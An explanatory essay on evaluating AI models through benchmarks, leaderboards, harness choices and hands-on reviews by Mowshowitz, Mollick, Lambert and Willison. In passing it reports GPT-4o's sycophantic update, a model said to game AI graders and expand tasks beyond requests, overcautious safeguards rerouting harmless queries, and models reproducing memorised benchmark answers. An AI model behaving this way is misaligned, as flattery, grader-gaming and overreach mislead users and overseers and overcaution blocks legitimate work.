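# Judging AI models by hands-on use: Zvi Mowshowitz, Simon Willison, Ethan Mollick and their critics

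## How new AI models are judged, and why some commentators distrust the scores

Evidence of how good a new AI model is comes mainly from benchmarks and hands-on use. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which makes it possible to compare models. In hands-on use, a person gives the model their own prompts, looks at the results and forms an overall impression. Practitioners call this a vibe check, or vibe-testing. Most of these models are large language models, the programs behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, which answer questions, write code and increasingly carry out long computer tasks on their own.

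Companies advertise their models with benchmark scores, and customers often use those scores to choose a model. A few widely read commentators publish judgements based on their own use of the models, to supplement the scores and sometimes to dispute them. Three of the best known are Zvi Mowshowitz, Simon Willison and Ethan Mollick.

Mowshowitz writes the newsletter *Don't Worry About the Vase*, which includes a long weekly update on AI and separate reviews of major models. His readers follow the field closely, many because they worry about where it is going. In *AI #196* (2026), he thanks them for trusting him to "curate and bring this information" to them.

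Willison is a programmer who co-created Django, a popular toolkit for building websites. He writes *Simon Willison's Weblog*, mainly for other software developers, and often covers a model on the day it comes out. He also asks new models to draw a pelican riding a bicycle.

Mollick is a professor at Wharton, the University of Pennsylvania's business school. His newsletter, *One Useful Thing*, is for managers, teachers and others who use AI at work but do not build it.

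All three still read benchmarks. Mowshowitz, reviewing a new OpenAI model in November 2026, reprinted a large chart of scores and said he found such charts useful. In *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (2026), Willison welcomed new coding results because the AI companies had not produced the figures. Mollick, in One Useful Thing's *Giving your AI a Job Interview*, grants that "benchmarking has real value" and that the tests, taken together, seem to track some underlying ability. He objects to relying on any one of them. Nobody knows, for instance, whether going from 84% to 85% on a test is as hard as going from 40% to 41%.

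### What happens at a release

The first scores for a new model come from its maker, which also chooses which tests to show. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026, the opening lines of its *GPT-6 Astra* reported scores of 98% on a set of very hard mathematics problems, 99.9% on a set of puzzle games and 100% on a test of hacking skill. For the follow-up model, GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI published graphs for nine benchmarks, one of them internal. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, pointed out that the first graph showed a competitor, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, at its most expensive setting for no evident reason. Some of the other graphs left out competitors altogether.

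Outside organisations then publish leaderboards, which are public rankings of models by benchmark score or users' votes. These are more independent, but they do not always settle which model is best. In the ranking by Artificial Analysis, a testing firm, the result depended on a setting that most users never change. Fable 5.2 led GPT-6.2 Astra at its maximum setting, but one step lower, as Mowshowitz noted, the leading models all tied at 62 points.

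Users publish their first reports in the same days, some much more careful than others. Four days after the GPT-6 Astra launch, the developer Ronacher (2026), in *Astra for Coding*, called it an incredibly impressive model but compared AI engineering to a system that demands ever more effort without improving output. Another user, in *It's just a model*, found that it handled a couple of real problems well, but admitted that they had not formally compared it with its rival. The AI critic Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, urged caution about the earliest reports because enthusiasts, but not skeptics, had got an advance look.

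Models that score well can still get poor reviews from users. GPT-6.2 Astra led or tied several outside rankings in November, yet most of the user feedback Mowshowitz gathered was negative. People found it brilliant at hard problems but poor at understanding what they had asked for. In *AI #197* (2026), Mowshowitz wrote that he was still mostly using Claude Opus 5.5, an older model from a competitor.

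### The vocabulary of distrust

Four terms recur in arguments about scores, and the first is "benchmark". A typical example is MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam with ten options per question. A model's score is the share of questions it gets right. One question, quoted with some bafflement in One Useful Thing, asks for the approximate mean cranial capacity of *Homo erectus*.

Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes a benchmark's questions or answers, which inflates the model's score. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) likens it to giving students the problems and solutions before the exam. OpenAI's researchers gave Google's Gemini 3 Flash only the ID number of one coding task, and the model returned details of the task and the official solution, including the line numbers of the change.

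A test is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. Ten entries in ARC Prize's *Results* all score 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, an older set of visual puzzles. On its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2, the same ten range from 89.2% to 95.8%, so the tie reflects the limits of the older test.

Benchmaxxing means training a model to score well on known tests without a matching gain in usefulness. A company might write thousands of practice exercises in the style of a benchmark, but copy none of its questions, and raise the score without customers noticing any improvement. Outsiders can rarely prove this, because a suspiciously high score may have other causes. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, observed that, judged by published scores alone, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 would be the best model for coding tasks that take many steps, ahead of GPT-6 and far ahead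 of Claude Fable 5.1. Marie did not believe Muse Spark was the best, and attributed much of the confusion to how little companies disclose about how they run the tests.

### A coding test that wore out

The benchmark SWE-bench Verified has several of these problems. It tests whether a model can repair real software, using 500 tasks drawn from 12 open-source Python projects. For each task, the model receives the project's code and a description of a fault, and writes a fix. To succeed, the fix must make certain hidden tests pass that failed before, while others must still pass, to show that it broke nothing else. OpenAI published the benchmark in August 2024 as a cleaned-up version of an earlier one, and its scores became standard in launch announcements.

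In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting it and advised other companies to do the same. The best scores had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the company wanted to know whether the remaining failures were the models' fault. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that its older model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in the tests or the description in 59.4% of the problems. One task asked for an improvement to a diagramming tool, but the hidden tests called a function by the name `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned, so a correct fix that used any other name failed.

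Those faulty tasks number about 82, or a sixth of the benchmark, so a model should have trouble legitimately scoring much above 84%.

Bad tests lowered scores, while contamination raised them because models had memorised some of the material. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required a parameter that the task description did not spell out, but the model's written reasoning included the parameter and roughly which version of Django had introduced it. OpenAI then probed one of its own models, one from Anthropic and one from Google, and found that all three could reproduce official fixes or exact wording for some tasks. Nobody could say how much these problems changed a particular model's score, so a gap of two or three points between rivals meant very little.

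OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a successor, then later audited that too. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and retracted its recommendation. Some of the faults raised models' scores because the tests weren't thorough enough to reject incomplete fixes.

Even a fix that legitimately passes a benchmark's tests may not be usable. The research organisation METR asked four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, to review fixes that had passed the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers came from three of the projects behind the benchmark. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that many of these fixes would not have been accepted. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code.) The study had only four reviewers, and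 their projects supplied only 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. Still, repairing the tests would not solve this problem, since maintainers also care about qualities that the tests do not check.

One response is to keep the scores but maintain the benchmarks better. Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that the research group Epoch AI now audits benchmarks, and Epoch AI's entry for *SWE-bench Verified* carries the label "Flawed". In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) wants every leaderboard to publish an audit trail that includes its checks for leaked answers, the hidden requirements in its tests and a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks.

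### One model, two scores

A benchmark can have sound questions and still produce a puzzling number, because a language model cannot take a test unaided. It needs a harness: software that passes it the questions, gives it tools and determines what it remembers from one step to the next. *Understanding AI Benchmarks* puts this as a formula,

score = f(model, settings, harness, scoring),

where a change to any of the four inputs can change the result. Epoch AI had a plain demonstration of this in February 2026. It upgraded its own testing software for SWE-bench Verified and ran key models again, and their scores rose significantly though the models were the same.

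The most public case concerns ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based games from the ARC Prize organisation. The games come without instructions, so a player has to explore, work out the goal and then reach it in few moves. Humans can solve all of them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two results for the September model. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes a model saves. It scored 99.9%, at lower cost, with an adapted harness that preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories.

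The full results show that the score depended heavily on memory. With the standard harness, it ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, depending on how much reasoning effort the testers allowed. With the adapted harness, it was at least 96.7%, even with reasoning switched off.

The pattern recurred in November with GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 100% with the setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one, according to the ARC Prize announcement that Mowshowitz quoted. ARC Prize's summary table shows the 100% score.

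OpenAI and ARC Prize had already argued over this in the summer. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8% on the official harness, which threw away its reasoning after each move. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports OpenAI's argument that a benchmark always measures a model together with the technical setup around it, and ARC Prize's reply that a fair comparison needs the same conditions for everyone. ARC Prize has since decided to report both figures because it considers them answers to different questions.

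The Next Web's headline *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* goes too far, since the adapted harness let the model keep what it had already worked out but did not solve any games itself. The standard figure is the better guide for comparing companies, though the adapted one may be closer to the daily experience of a customer whose product includes those memory features. Writing on launch day, Willison called the 99.9% impressive and sensibly gave the 62.7% in the same sentence.

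### Adding up strangers' preferences

A third method, between the fixed test and the individual impression, is to collect votes from many users. It grew out of a website once called Chatbot Arena, then LMArena and now Arena. A visitor types any prompt, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer before learning which models they were. In AI Engineer's *What Do Models Still Suck At?* (2026), a talk by Peter Gostev of Arena, he reported more than 5.5 million votes on text answers and roughly 700 models.

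The votes become a ranking through the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of turning pairwise contests into ratings. It assigns each AI model a strength *s* and supposes that voters prefer A to B with probability

P(A beats B) = *s*<sub>A</sub> / (*s*<sub>A</sub> + *s*<sub>B</sub>).

A computer then finds the model strengths that best fit all the votes, and Arena presents them on a scale like the one used to rate chess players. On the usual version of that scale, a model with a 100-point lead over another wins about 64% of the time.

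From early on, some people found this more convincing than exam scores. In July 2024, Willison (2024) quoted the journalist Benj Edwards, who called it "vibemarking" and thought it a better way to judge new models. The method has no answer key to leak and no maximum score. But many visitors ask easy questions, and they compare bare models given a generic instruction, not the finished products that people use. *Understanding AI Benchmarks* lists those weaknesses and also unfair testing by AI companies, citing the 2025 paper *The Leaderboard Illusion*. The complaint was that some large developers could privately test many unreleased versions of a model and publish only the best result.

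Arena has since released some of its data, including 5,000 conversations on expert-level tasks, and it separates expert requests from casual ones. Gostev also reported that, in contests between the top 25 models, the share of votes marking both answers as bad fell from 17–20% to about 9% as models learned to reason at length. This figure is useful because a ranking alone cannot show whether the winner was any good. However, Arena still offers private evaluations, and better data about the votes does not by itself resolve the complaint about private testing.

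The leaderboard also doesn't record why people voted as they did. A developer or manager choosing a model can see that thousands of people preferred one answer to another, but still has to find out what they liked about it.

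## The case for hands-on use: Zvi Mowshowitz, Ethan Mollick and Nathan Lambert

Mowshowitz devotes much of a typical review to people's reasons for liking or disliking a model. For example, in his review of Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released in 2026 about six weeks after the previous version, he went through the company's claims, dozens of scores and many user comments before reaching a verdict.

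### From the system card to the verdict

Mowshowitz starts with the system card, the long document in which a developer reports its own tests of a new model. The tests cover ordinary abilities as well as dangers, such as whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic's cards also assess "model welfare", meaning what the model appears to prefer or dislike, in case it has interests that matter. Mowshowitz uses the welfare section even when judging ability. He thinks of a model as a mind whose traits make sense together, so one oddity may explain another elsewhere.

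He then went through the official benchmarks quickly, rounding the scores. Opus 4.8 rose from its predecessor's 64.3% to 69.2% on SWE-bench Pro, from 69.3% to 96.7% on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, and by one point on OfficeQA. He dismissed one well-known science exam as saturated. No single score meant much to him, but he thought that together they consistently placed Opus 4.8 about midway between its predecessor and Mythos, a stronger model that Anthropic had so far kept from the general public.

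He then looks for tests by people outside the company, and for Opus 4.8 the results were mixed. Andon Labs runs Vending-Bench, a simulation in which a model manages a vending machine business. Opus 4.8 did worse at it than the older Opus 4.7. It bargained badly, charged too much, let the machine run empty and in one run sent more than $9,000 to a supplier running a scam. But the publication Every ranked Opus 4.8 first on its own engineering test, by 63 points to 62, and called it the best model it had tried for writing. Someone who saw only one of these reports would have thought the model either a step backwards or the clear leader, depending on the report. Mowshowitz wants dozens of data points from a variety of sources mainly because single results can mislead in this way.

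Mowshowitz relies on a reaction thread for users' opinions, a public post asking readers about their experience of a new model. He sorts the replies by subject (honesty, laziness, coding and so on) and argues with some of them. He thinks these reactions need "volume and calibration", because some people will call a new model terrible and others wonderful whatever its quality, and many "draw global conclusions from local data". Volume helps because a complaint from twenty people is harder to dismiss than a complaint from one. Calibration means knowing how many complaints a good model normally attracts. Mowshowitz has read many of these threads and presumably has a sense of this, but he gave no formula that others could apply.

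His own use played a smaller part than one might expect. He hadn't done a coding project since the release and said he was relying on other people's accounts of how the model coded. He had noticed that it was faster. He had not met the harshness that many users complained about, and he suspected this was because the product's memory feature identified him to Claude. One reader found that the model kept pushing back in incognito mode, but not when it could draw on their earlier conversations. Two people can therefore describe the same model accurately and still disagree about how it behaves. Most benchmarks would miss this because they start each task without any memory of earlier conversations.

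He concluded that Opus 4.8 was a modest upgrade and the best model then available. He would use it for most things but would want another model for negotiations and similar contests.

### Where scores and users agreed, and where they did not

Users of Opus 4.8 can choose how much effort it puts into thinking, and some evidence suggests that the highest setting can make it perform worse. One user called the maximum "a mess" and the next setting down excellent. When Andon Labs repeated its vending simulation, Opus 4.8 had also done much better on high effort than on maximum, though still worse than its predecessor. Andon Labs suspected that long reasoning filled the model's working memory, so that it had to condense its notes more often and lost more information. Mowshowitz connected the user's remark with the performance curves and suggested that people should often avoid the maximum setting.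 The social media remark and the simulation would each have been weak evidence for this alone, but they support the same conclusion.

Benchmark results and user reports differed on sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Opus 4.8 scored 4.5 out of 5 on a sycophancy benchmark, the best result so far. Yet one user said the model had found the makings of a great CEO in a four-year-old who stayed calm after being sick on a family road trip. Several others had the opposite complaint, that the model disagreed with them for the sake of disagreeing. When one of them conceded that his idea was flawed, the model began pointing out its merits. Flattery may well have declined, as the benchmark indicated, but a model can score well for avoiding flattery and still argue for no reason.

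### The same method in November 2026

Mowshowitz still worked this way in November. He covered Anthropic's new system card in one post and the model's abilities in another five days later. In the earlier post, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he explained that after so many system cards he now concentrates on what is new. He took the same approach to OpenAI's card in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), six days before the review of GPT-6.2 Astra's abilities.

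The verdicts have changed more than the procedure, because there are now several very good models and users need to know when to use each. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) recommended Claude Fable 5.2 for tasks that are unusually hard, long or complex. For most everyday purposes he did not find it noticeably better than the cheaper Opus 5.5, and for editing he found it worse. Official results gave this preference some support, as Opus 5.5 kept a small lead on two benchmarks in which a judge grades a finished piece of work.

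Mowshowitz does not always follow his own rule about single scores. When Fable 5.2 made a large gain on the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark built from real freelance projects, he thought this alone established that the model could do work that had previously been impossible. That seems reasonable for a test so close to paid work, but it means he gives some data points far more weight than others, and readers have to infer which.

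Mowshowitz also draws evidence from his own habits. In *AI #176 Part 1*, he reported that an earlier Fable had become his trusted fact checker and copy editor. He admitted that he could have used Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 for this, and probably should have, but neither had seemed good enough to justify the effort of starting. Benchmarks do not measure whether a model is good enough to justify that effort, which matters a good deal to someone deciding whether to change how they work.

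### Mollick's job interview

Mollick argued in One Useful Thing in late 2025 that the few sound benchmarks concentrate on mathematics, science, reasoning and coding. That leaves little basis for comparing models on writing, sociological analysis, business advice or empathy. Mollick suggests interviewing a model for such work, as an employer would interview a job candidate.

The simplest interview is a favourite prompt. Mollick has long asked image and video models for an otter on an airplane, which gives him a sense of how well a model understands how things in a scene relate to one another. He asks other models to write code for the control panel of a starship. In one of his writing prompts, he asks for a single paragraph about a person who has been told they may speak only ten thousand more words in their life. The person has 47 left and is holding their newborn child.

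Readers can check part of this exercise by counting the words the character uses up, but they would have to share Mollick's taste to accept his other judgments. Gemini 2.5 Pro miscounted. GPT-5 Thinking counted correctly but wrote in extravagant metaphors, which somewhat weakened the story, and Mollick doubted that a real parent would have used all 47 words. Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model, produced some interesting phrases and a plot that didn't quite make sense. Mollick thought the results showed why people regard Claude 4.5 Sonnet as a strong writer.

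Mollick acknowledges this method's weaknesses. A model gives a different answer each time, a better prompt might have changed the result, and the judge is relying on feeling. So for his next example, he invented GuacaDrone, a company that delivers guacamole by drone, and asked each of several models ten times to rate its viability from 1 to 10.

Averaging repeated ratings reduces random error. If a model's ratings scatter at random around a typical value, the average of ten independent ratings has a typical error about a third (1/√10) as large as that of a single rating. A gap between models that remains after averaging is therefore likely to be a lasting difference. Mollick found that each model's ratings were quite consistent but that the models differed widely from one another. Grok and Microsoft Copilot rated GuacaDrone highly, while GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 gave it lower ratings. Mollick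 would have given it a 2 at most.

Ratings of one silly company cannot establish that Grok is too generous about business ideas in general, and there is no correct rating to compare the answers with. But if a business took advice from one model thousands of times, a consistent difference of three or four points would push many of its decisions in the same direction, and a test of factual knowledge would not reveal the difference.

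This is why Mollick distinguishes between individuals and organisations. A person choosing a model for their own daily work can run an otter test and trust their impression, because they will soon notice if they were wrong and can switch. An organisation needs to test models on realistic versions of its own tasks, run each test several times and have experts grade the results.

His template for this is GDPval, an OpenAI study. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote realistic assignments that would take a human expert four to seven hours on average. AI models and other paid experts did the work, and a third group of experts graded it without knowing whether a human or an AI had produced it. The best models at the time beat the humans at software development and personal financial advice, but did clearly worse than pharmacists, industrial engineers and real estate agents.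 ChatGPT did better than Claude at sales management but worse at financial advice.

This standard is demanding, because grading took more than an hour per question and Mollick wants companies to repeat their own interviews several times a year as new models appear. He is in effect recommending that they build a private benchmark, with better questions and better graders than most public ones.

### When the favourite prompts become too easy

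By 2026 Mollick's small prompts had begun to become less useful, much as the public tests had. One Useful Thing's *Sign of the future* showed a new image generator going far beyond an otter on a plane. It produced the first page of an academic paper about the otter test and a gallery of otters in the styles of Klimt, Rothko and others, with readable labels. In October, Mollick (2026) announced in *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)* that models could now pass the otter test.

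In the same post he described the end of a famous benchmark, METR's estimate of how long a task, in hours of human work, a model could complete from a single prompt with at least a 50% chance of success. The estimate rose from about four minutes in 2024 to 17 hours in April 2026. METR then said that it could no longer measure this length accurately with its existing methods.

Mollick has since moved to larger projects, which he judges with his own professional knowledge. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) told Fable to launch a business that would make him at least $20,000 in a year for no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. It screened 22 ideas and settled on a newsletter telling equipment sales reps which parks and water projects local governments were about to fund. For the first issue, it read public agendas from 201 city and county governments. Mollick teaches entrepreneurship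 and regularly evaluates business plans, and he would have been impressed to get this one from a team of MBA students after a semester's work. But he stopped before the launch, partly because he worried that the business would give customers too little for their money, so he did not learn whether Fable could run the business it had planned.

In another project, Mollick asked Fable to recreate a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941, and to make it fun. He cross-checked the work with help from other AIs and found no major errors, but the first version was joyless and the second resembled a children's game. When he asked why a poem's rhythm or word choice mattered, Fable wrote confident readings that ignored what Auden had said about the poems. It fixed each fault within minutes once he pointed it out, but identified none of them itself. Mollick could not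 always tell whether the model's taste or his own instructions were to blame.

Results like these are hard to convey to other people. In *What it feels like to work with Mythos*, written in June about an earlier Fable, Mollick (2026) observed that many of the most impressive results would interest only a small portion of his readers. His examples were a sophisticated social science paper and a ten-page rhyming poem about a haircut, with every word beginning with *s*. He showed his readers some games instead, because anyone can play a game and form an opinion.

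The same difficulty explains why he wants so many different people to try the models. In an interview for Sana's *A case for friction, mentorship, and experimentation in the AI era*, Mollick said every job has a "micro frontier", the particular things AI does well or badly there. Only people who know the job well can find it. AI companies, he said, have no department that maps what their models can do for a supply chain manager at a German car company, so such a manager's impression may be the only evidence anyone has.

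### Lambert's "post-benchmark era"

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter *Interconnects*, puts less weight on release-day scores than Mowshowitz or Mollick does. On February 5, 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both released models for coding agents, programs that edit files and run commands on their own. Lambert wrote in the newsletter post *Opus 4.6, Codex 5.3, and the post-benchmark era* (2026) that reactions based on benchmarks now "barely matter" and that he had barely looked at the scores for these two models.

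Lambert argued that between about 2023 and 2025, while companies were still adding basic functions such as tool use and lengthy reasoning, people could feel a rise in the scores when they used a chatbot. By 2026 the leading models all had these functions and differed in smaller, more practical ways. He could ask Claude Opus 4.6 to tidy up a branch of a project and submit the changes, and generally trust it to understand what he meant. OpenAI's Codex 5.3 needed more detailed instructions for such chores and sometimes skipped files or put things in odd places. He accepted that Codex had a small edge on difficult coding problems, but based this largely on what others had written. Several of his most trusted friends were enthusiastic about Codex, but he had not been able to get the same benefit from it.

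He also gave two examples of misleading scores. Google's Gemini 3 Pro came out in November 2025 with excellent results, and commentators talked of Google regaining the lead. Two months later, according to Lambert, it had effectively no impact among leading coding agents. Anthropic's Claude 4, released in May 2025, improved only slightly on benchmarks but much more in real use. Lambert was skeptical of Anthropic's bet on coding at the time but changed his mind a month later.

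These examples are stronger evidence about products than about models. Lambert attributes much of Claude's advantage to Claude Code, the program developers use it through, and Gemini might have done better in a program people liked as much. But developers have to choose a whole product, and the scores predicted poorly which one they would want.

Lambert (2026) softened the claim a little in April. In *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, he described benchmarks for agents as being in a decent place but said his personal confidence in benchmarks was at a relative low. He said the focus of testing shifts every 12 to 18 months, and the industry gets better at measuring one kind of work the longer it concentrates on it. If he is right, the scores might become more informative again once the focus settles. Meanwhile, he advises using several models all the time and describing the differences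 clearly, while Mowshowitz responds to the same noisy scores by collecting more of them.

### What people noticed and the tests missed

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and soon had to withdraw the update. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

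OpenAI later explained how this had got past its checks. Its automatic tests generally looked good, as did its A/B tests, which compare the responses of users given the new version with everyone else's. Some of the expert testers who had tried the model by hand said its behavior "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy, and the company went ahead with the release.

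Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was trusting the automatic tests and A/B results over the testers' vibe checks. That is a fair reading, but the episode does not support relying on every kind of hands-on impression. The A/B tests also recorded users' reactions, and those users seemed to like the model. The useful warning came from a few experts who sensed a change but could not yet name the problem.

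Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, had a different problem. It had the best scores of any public model, but Anthropic had attached classifiers, separate programs that switched the conversation to the weaker Opus 4.8 when they detected a dangerous subject. Mollick found that the safeguards essentially ruled out cybersecurity work. Other users reported being switched to Opus 4.8 over a question in pure mathematics, a paper on the ethics of spreading life through space and, in one case, the word "hi". Anthropic had knowingly accepted false alarms to miss fewer real dangers. Customers could tell little from the published scores about how often they would encounter a false alarm, and Mowshowitz wanted each score to come with the share of tasks that had triggered the safeguards.

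In November, tests and hands-on use gave different impressions of a model's alignment, roughly whether it does what people want and stays within proper limits. The research firm SemiAnalysis reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 37.6% on the alignment part of its GDPx benchmark, against a previous best of 9.3%. Much of the gain came from healthcare and insurance tasks, in which the model asked permission before acting and did not leak personal data. Mowshowitz nevertheless judged it "pretty misaligned". He thought it was very good at producing what an AI grader would reward and often expanded tasks beyond what the user had asked for. Both findings could be true, since a model that asks before touching a patient's records may still misread a programmer's request. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had conceded at the launch that the company had more to do to make its models "nice to work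 with", and said it would prioritize this in upcoming releases.

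## Simon Willison's pelican test and what it has shown

Willison gives each new model the same one-line prompt: "Generate an SVG of a pelican riding a bicycle". An SVG is a text file that lists shapes, with the position, size and color of each, and a web browser draws the picture from it. A language model that only writes text can therefore draw by writing SVG code.

Drawing a pelican on a bicycle well is hard because the model has to decide where every line goes without seeing the result. A bicycle looks wrong unless its frame connects to both wheels, and a pelican has an awkward shape. AI Engineer's *What Pelicans on Bicycles Reveal About LLM Progress*, a summary of a talk Willison gave in 2025, points out that the scene is also anatomically implausible. The model has to invent a way for the bird to reach the pedals.

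Willison announced the test in October 2024 in *Pelicans on a bicycle*. He chose the subject because he liked pelicans and was pretty sure the training data did not yet include an SVG of one on a bicycle. He ran the prompt on 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. One drawing by Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed two circles joined by a triangle, with a grey oval on top and a banana-shaped beak.

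Willison publishes the picture with a few remarks instead of awarding points. He usually comments on whether the frame is the right shape, whether the bird has a leg on each side of it, whether the feet reach the pedals and whether the beak has a proper pouch. Readers can look at the same picture and disagree, which is harder to do with a score of 84%.

Willison once automated the judging, when he had about 30 drawings. He made 500 pairs and had a cheap model, GPT-4.1 Mini, pick the better picture in each and explain its choice. The judging cost 18 cents and produced a ranking much like Arena's, with a model in place of the voters.

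### A joke that worked for a while

Willison calls the test a joke, meant mainly as a comment on how absurd it is to compare models. He was surprised that more useful models generally drew better pelicans. The 2024 drawings were junk, but by February 2026 Gemini 3.1 Pro could produce one good enough to print, with a fish in the bicycle's basket.

Willison observed this link between pelican quality and usefulness over many releases, but he did not calculate a correlation. Almost everything about language models improved in those 16 months, so pelicans would have improved along with usefulness even if the two were barely related. The test had a weaker record of separating two models released in the same week, which is what a buyer needs it to do. Around November 2025, five models in turn were informally considered the best. In *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes* (2026), Willison thought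 that Gemini 3 had drawn the best pelican of the five but that most practitioners would name Claude Opus 4.5 as the best model.

The clearest failure came on April 16, 2026, when Alibaba and Anthropic released models on the same morning. Willison ran a compressed 20.9GB version of Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on his own laptop. It drew a correctly shaped bicycle and a pelican with what he called a dorky-looking pouch. Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic's new flagship, got the bicycle frame wrong. When he tried again at the maximum thinking level, Opus got the frame wrong in a different way.

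In his post on the two drawings, Willison (2026) very much doubted that a 21GB file was more powerful or useful than Anthropic's latest model. He wrote that even the loose connection between how well a model draws pelicans and how useful it is "has been broken". A month later he told a conference audience that the test had firmly exceeded its limits as a benchmark.

### The pelicans since April

He kept using it anyway, and in September he found it "surprisingly useful". In *The Pelican comparison grid for Astra is pretty interesting* (2026), Willison compared GPT-6 Astra's drawings with those of three older OpenAI models at every level of reasoning effort, and gave the cost of each. Astra's cheapest pelican, at 9.55 cents, was better than any of GPT-5.6 Sol's. The grid also showed that the prompt came to 16 tokens, the units in which models read text, for Astra and the small Luna model,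 but 26 for Sol and Terra. Willison wondered whether Astra and Luna were more closely related than OpenAI had disclosed.

A customer can use a grid like this to see what they get by paying for a higher effort setting. In November, Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen drew a plain bird on flat green ground for 3.99 cents at its high setting. At the next setting up, the drawing cost six times as much and was a beach scene that Willison considered competitive with the more expensive Gemini 4 Neon.

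Comparisons between models were less dependable. Meta's Muse Ember drew pelicans about as good as those from Muse Wonder, which costs 40 times as much, and Willison (2026) found that Ember's reasoning levels did not correspond to the quality of its pictures. Claude Fable 5.2, which leads the Artificial Analysis index, used 128,000 tokens of thinking at maximum effort and returned no drawing. At the next lower setting, it drew a good one with weird little fingers on the handlebars.

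By then most leading models could draw a decent pelican. GPT-6.2 Astra's best, from mid-November, had layered feathers, a hooked bill and feet on the correct sides of the frame. GLM-5.4, a Chinese model that Willison tried on November 23, did less well. He could recognise the pelican, but the bicycle did not look as if it would steer.

Willison has added a harder prompt. It asks for a 3D animation, based on real map data, in which Yonkers, a city just north of New York, stands up as a giant robot and stomps around Manhattan, Queens and Brooklyn. He thought neither GPT-6.2 model turned Yonkers into a robot as well as Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon had.

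The pelicans can also help identify a model, because each model family has a recognisable drawing style. Willison has used this to guess the identity of unnamed preview models. Claire Vo, who runs an AI product for managers, found pelican prompts among the traffic from people abusing her free trials. Willison presumes they wanted to find out which model they were getting.

### Do AI companies train for it?

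Nearly every time Willison posts a pelican, someone asks how he knows that the companies aren't training for it. His main answer, in *What happens if AI labs train for pelicans riding bicycles?* (2025), was that they would get caught. If a model drew a superb pelican on a bicycle, he would test it on other creatures and vehicles, and much worse drawings would expose the training. He added that even the best pelicans of the time looked "laughably awful", so any such training wasn't working well. Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI employee, had also denied that the company optimised for SVG art. Willison joked that his real plan was to trick several companies into spending vast resources on cheating until he got a great pelican.

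Google has noticed the test. In February 2026 its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, posted a video of an animated pelican on a bicycle, along with a frog on a penny-farthing, a giraffe in a tiny car and a turtle doing tricks on a skateboard. In October Willison (2026) said Google's staff were the only ones he knew to have invested in SVG specifically. Investing in SVG is different from training on one prompt, since it gives Google's customers better drawings of everything. But it can still weaken the test, because work on SVG will produce better pelicans whether or not the model improves at anything else.

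Willison keeps some backup prompts secret for checking suspicious results. The April result gave him "a little glint of suspicion", so he used one that asked for a flamingo riding a unicycle. Qwen won again. Its flamingo wore sunglasses and a bow tie and seemed to be smoking, while the one from Opus was competent but dull. Willison concluded that Qwen was not cheating. That prompt is no longer secret, and it was a fairly weak check because it also asked for a large bird on a pedalled vehicle.

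A Hacker News user, Topfi, asked the same two models to draw a sloth riding a skateboard and got the opposite result. Qwen's sloth was barely recognisable and Opus did far better. Topfi had earlier found the same pattern in Grok 4 Fast, which drew a fairly consistent pelican but a very poor mushroom in a rowboat. Topfi did not claim to know whether the companies had trained for the test deliberately or had failed to clean their data, but considered the test polluted either way.

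These examples show that a model can draw a good pelican and a bad sloth, so the pelican is not a reliable test of drawing in general. They are weaker evidence that models were trained to draw the pelican, because Topfi showed one picture per model and was looking for a failure, and a model can draw the same thing well once and badly the next time. Other odd requests have produced good drawings. When someone suggested a North Virginia opossum on an e-scooter, GLM-5.1 produced an animated one with the caption "Cruising the commonwealth since dusk", and Willison found that other models did not come close.

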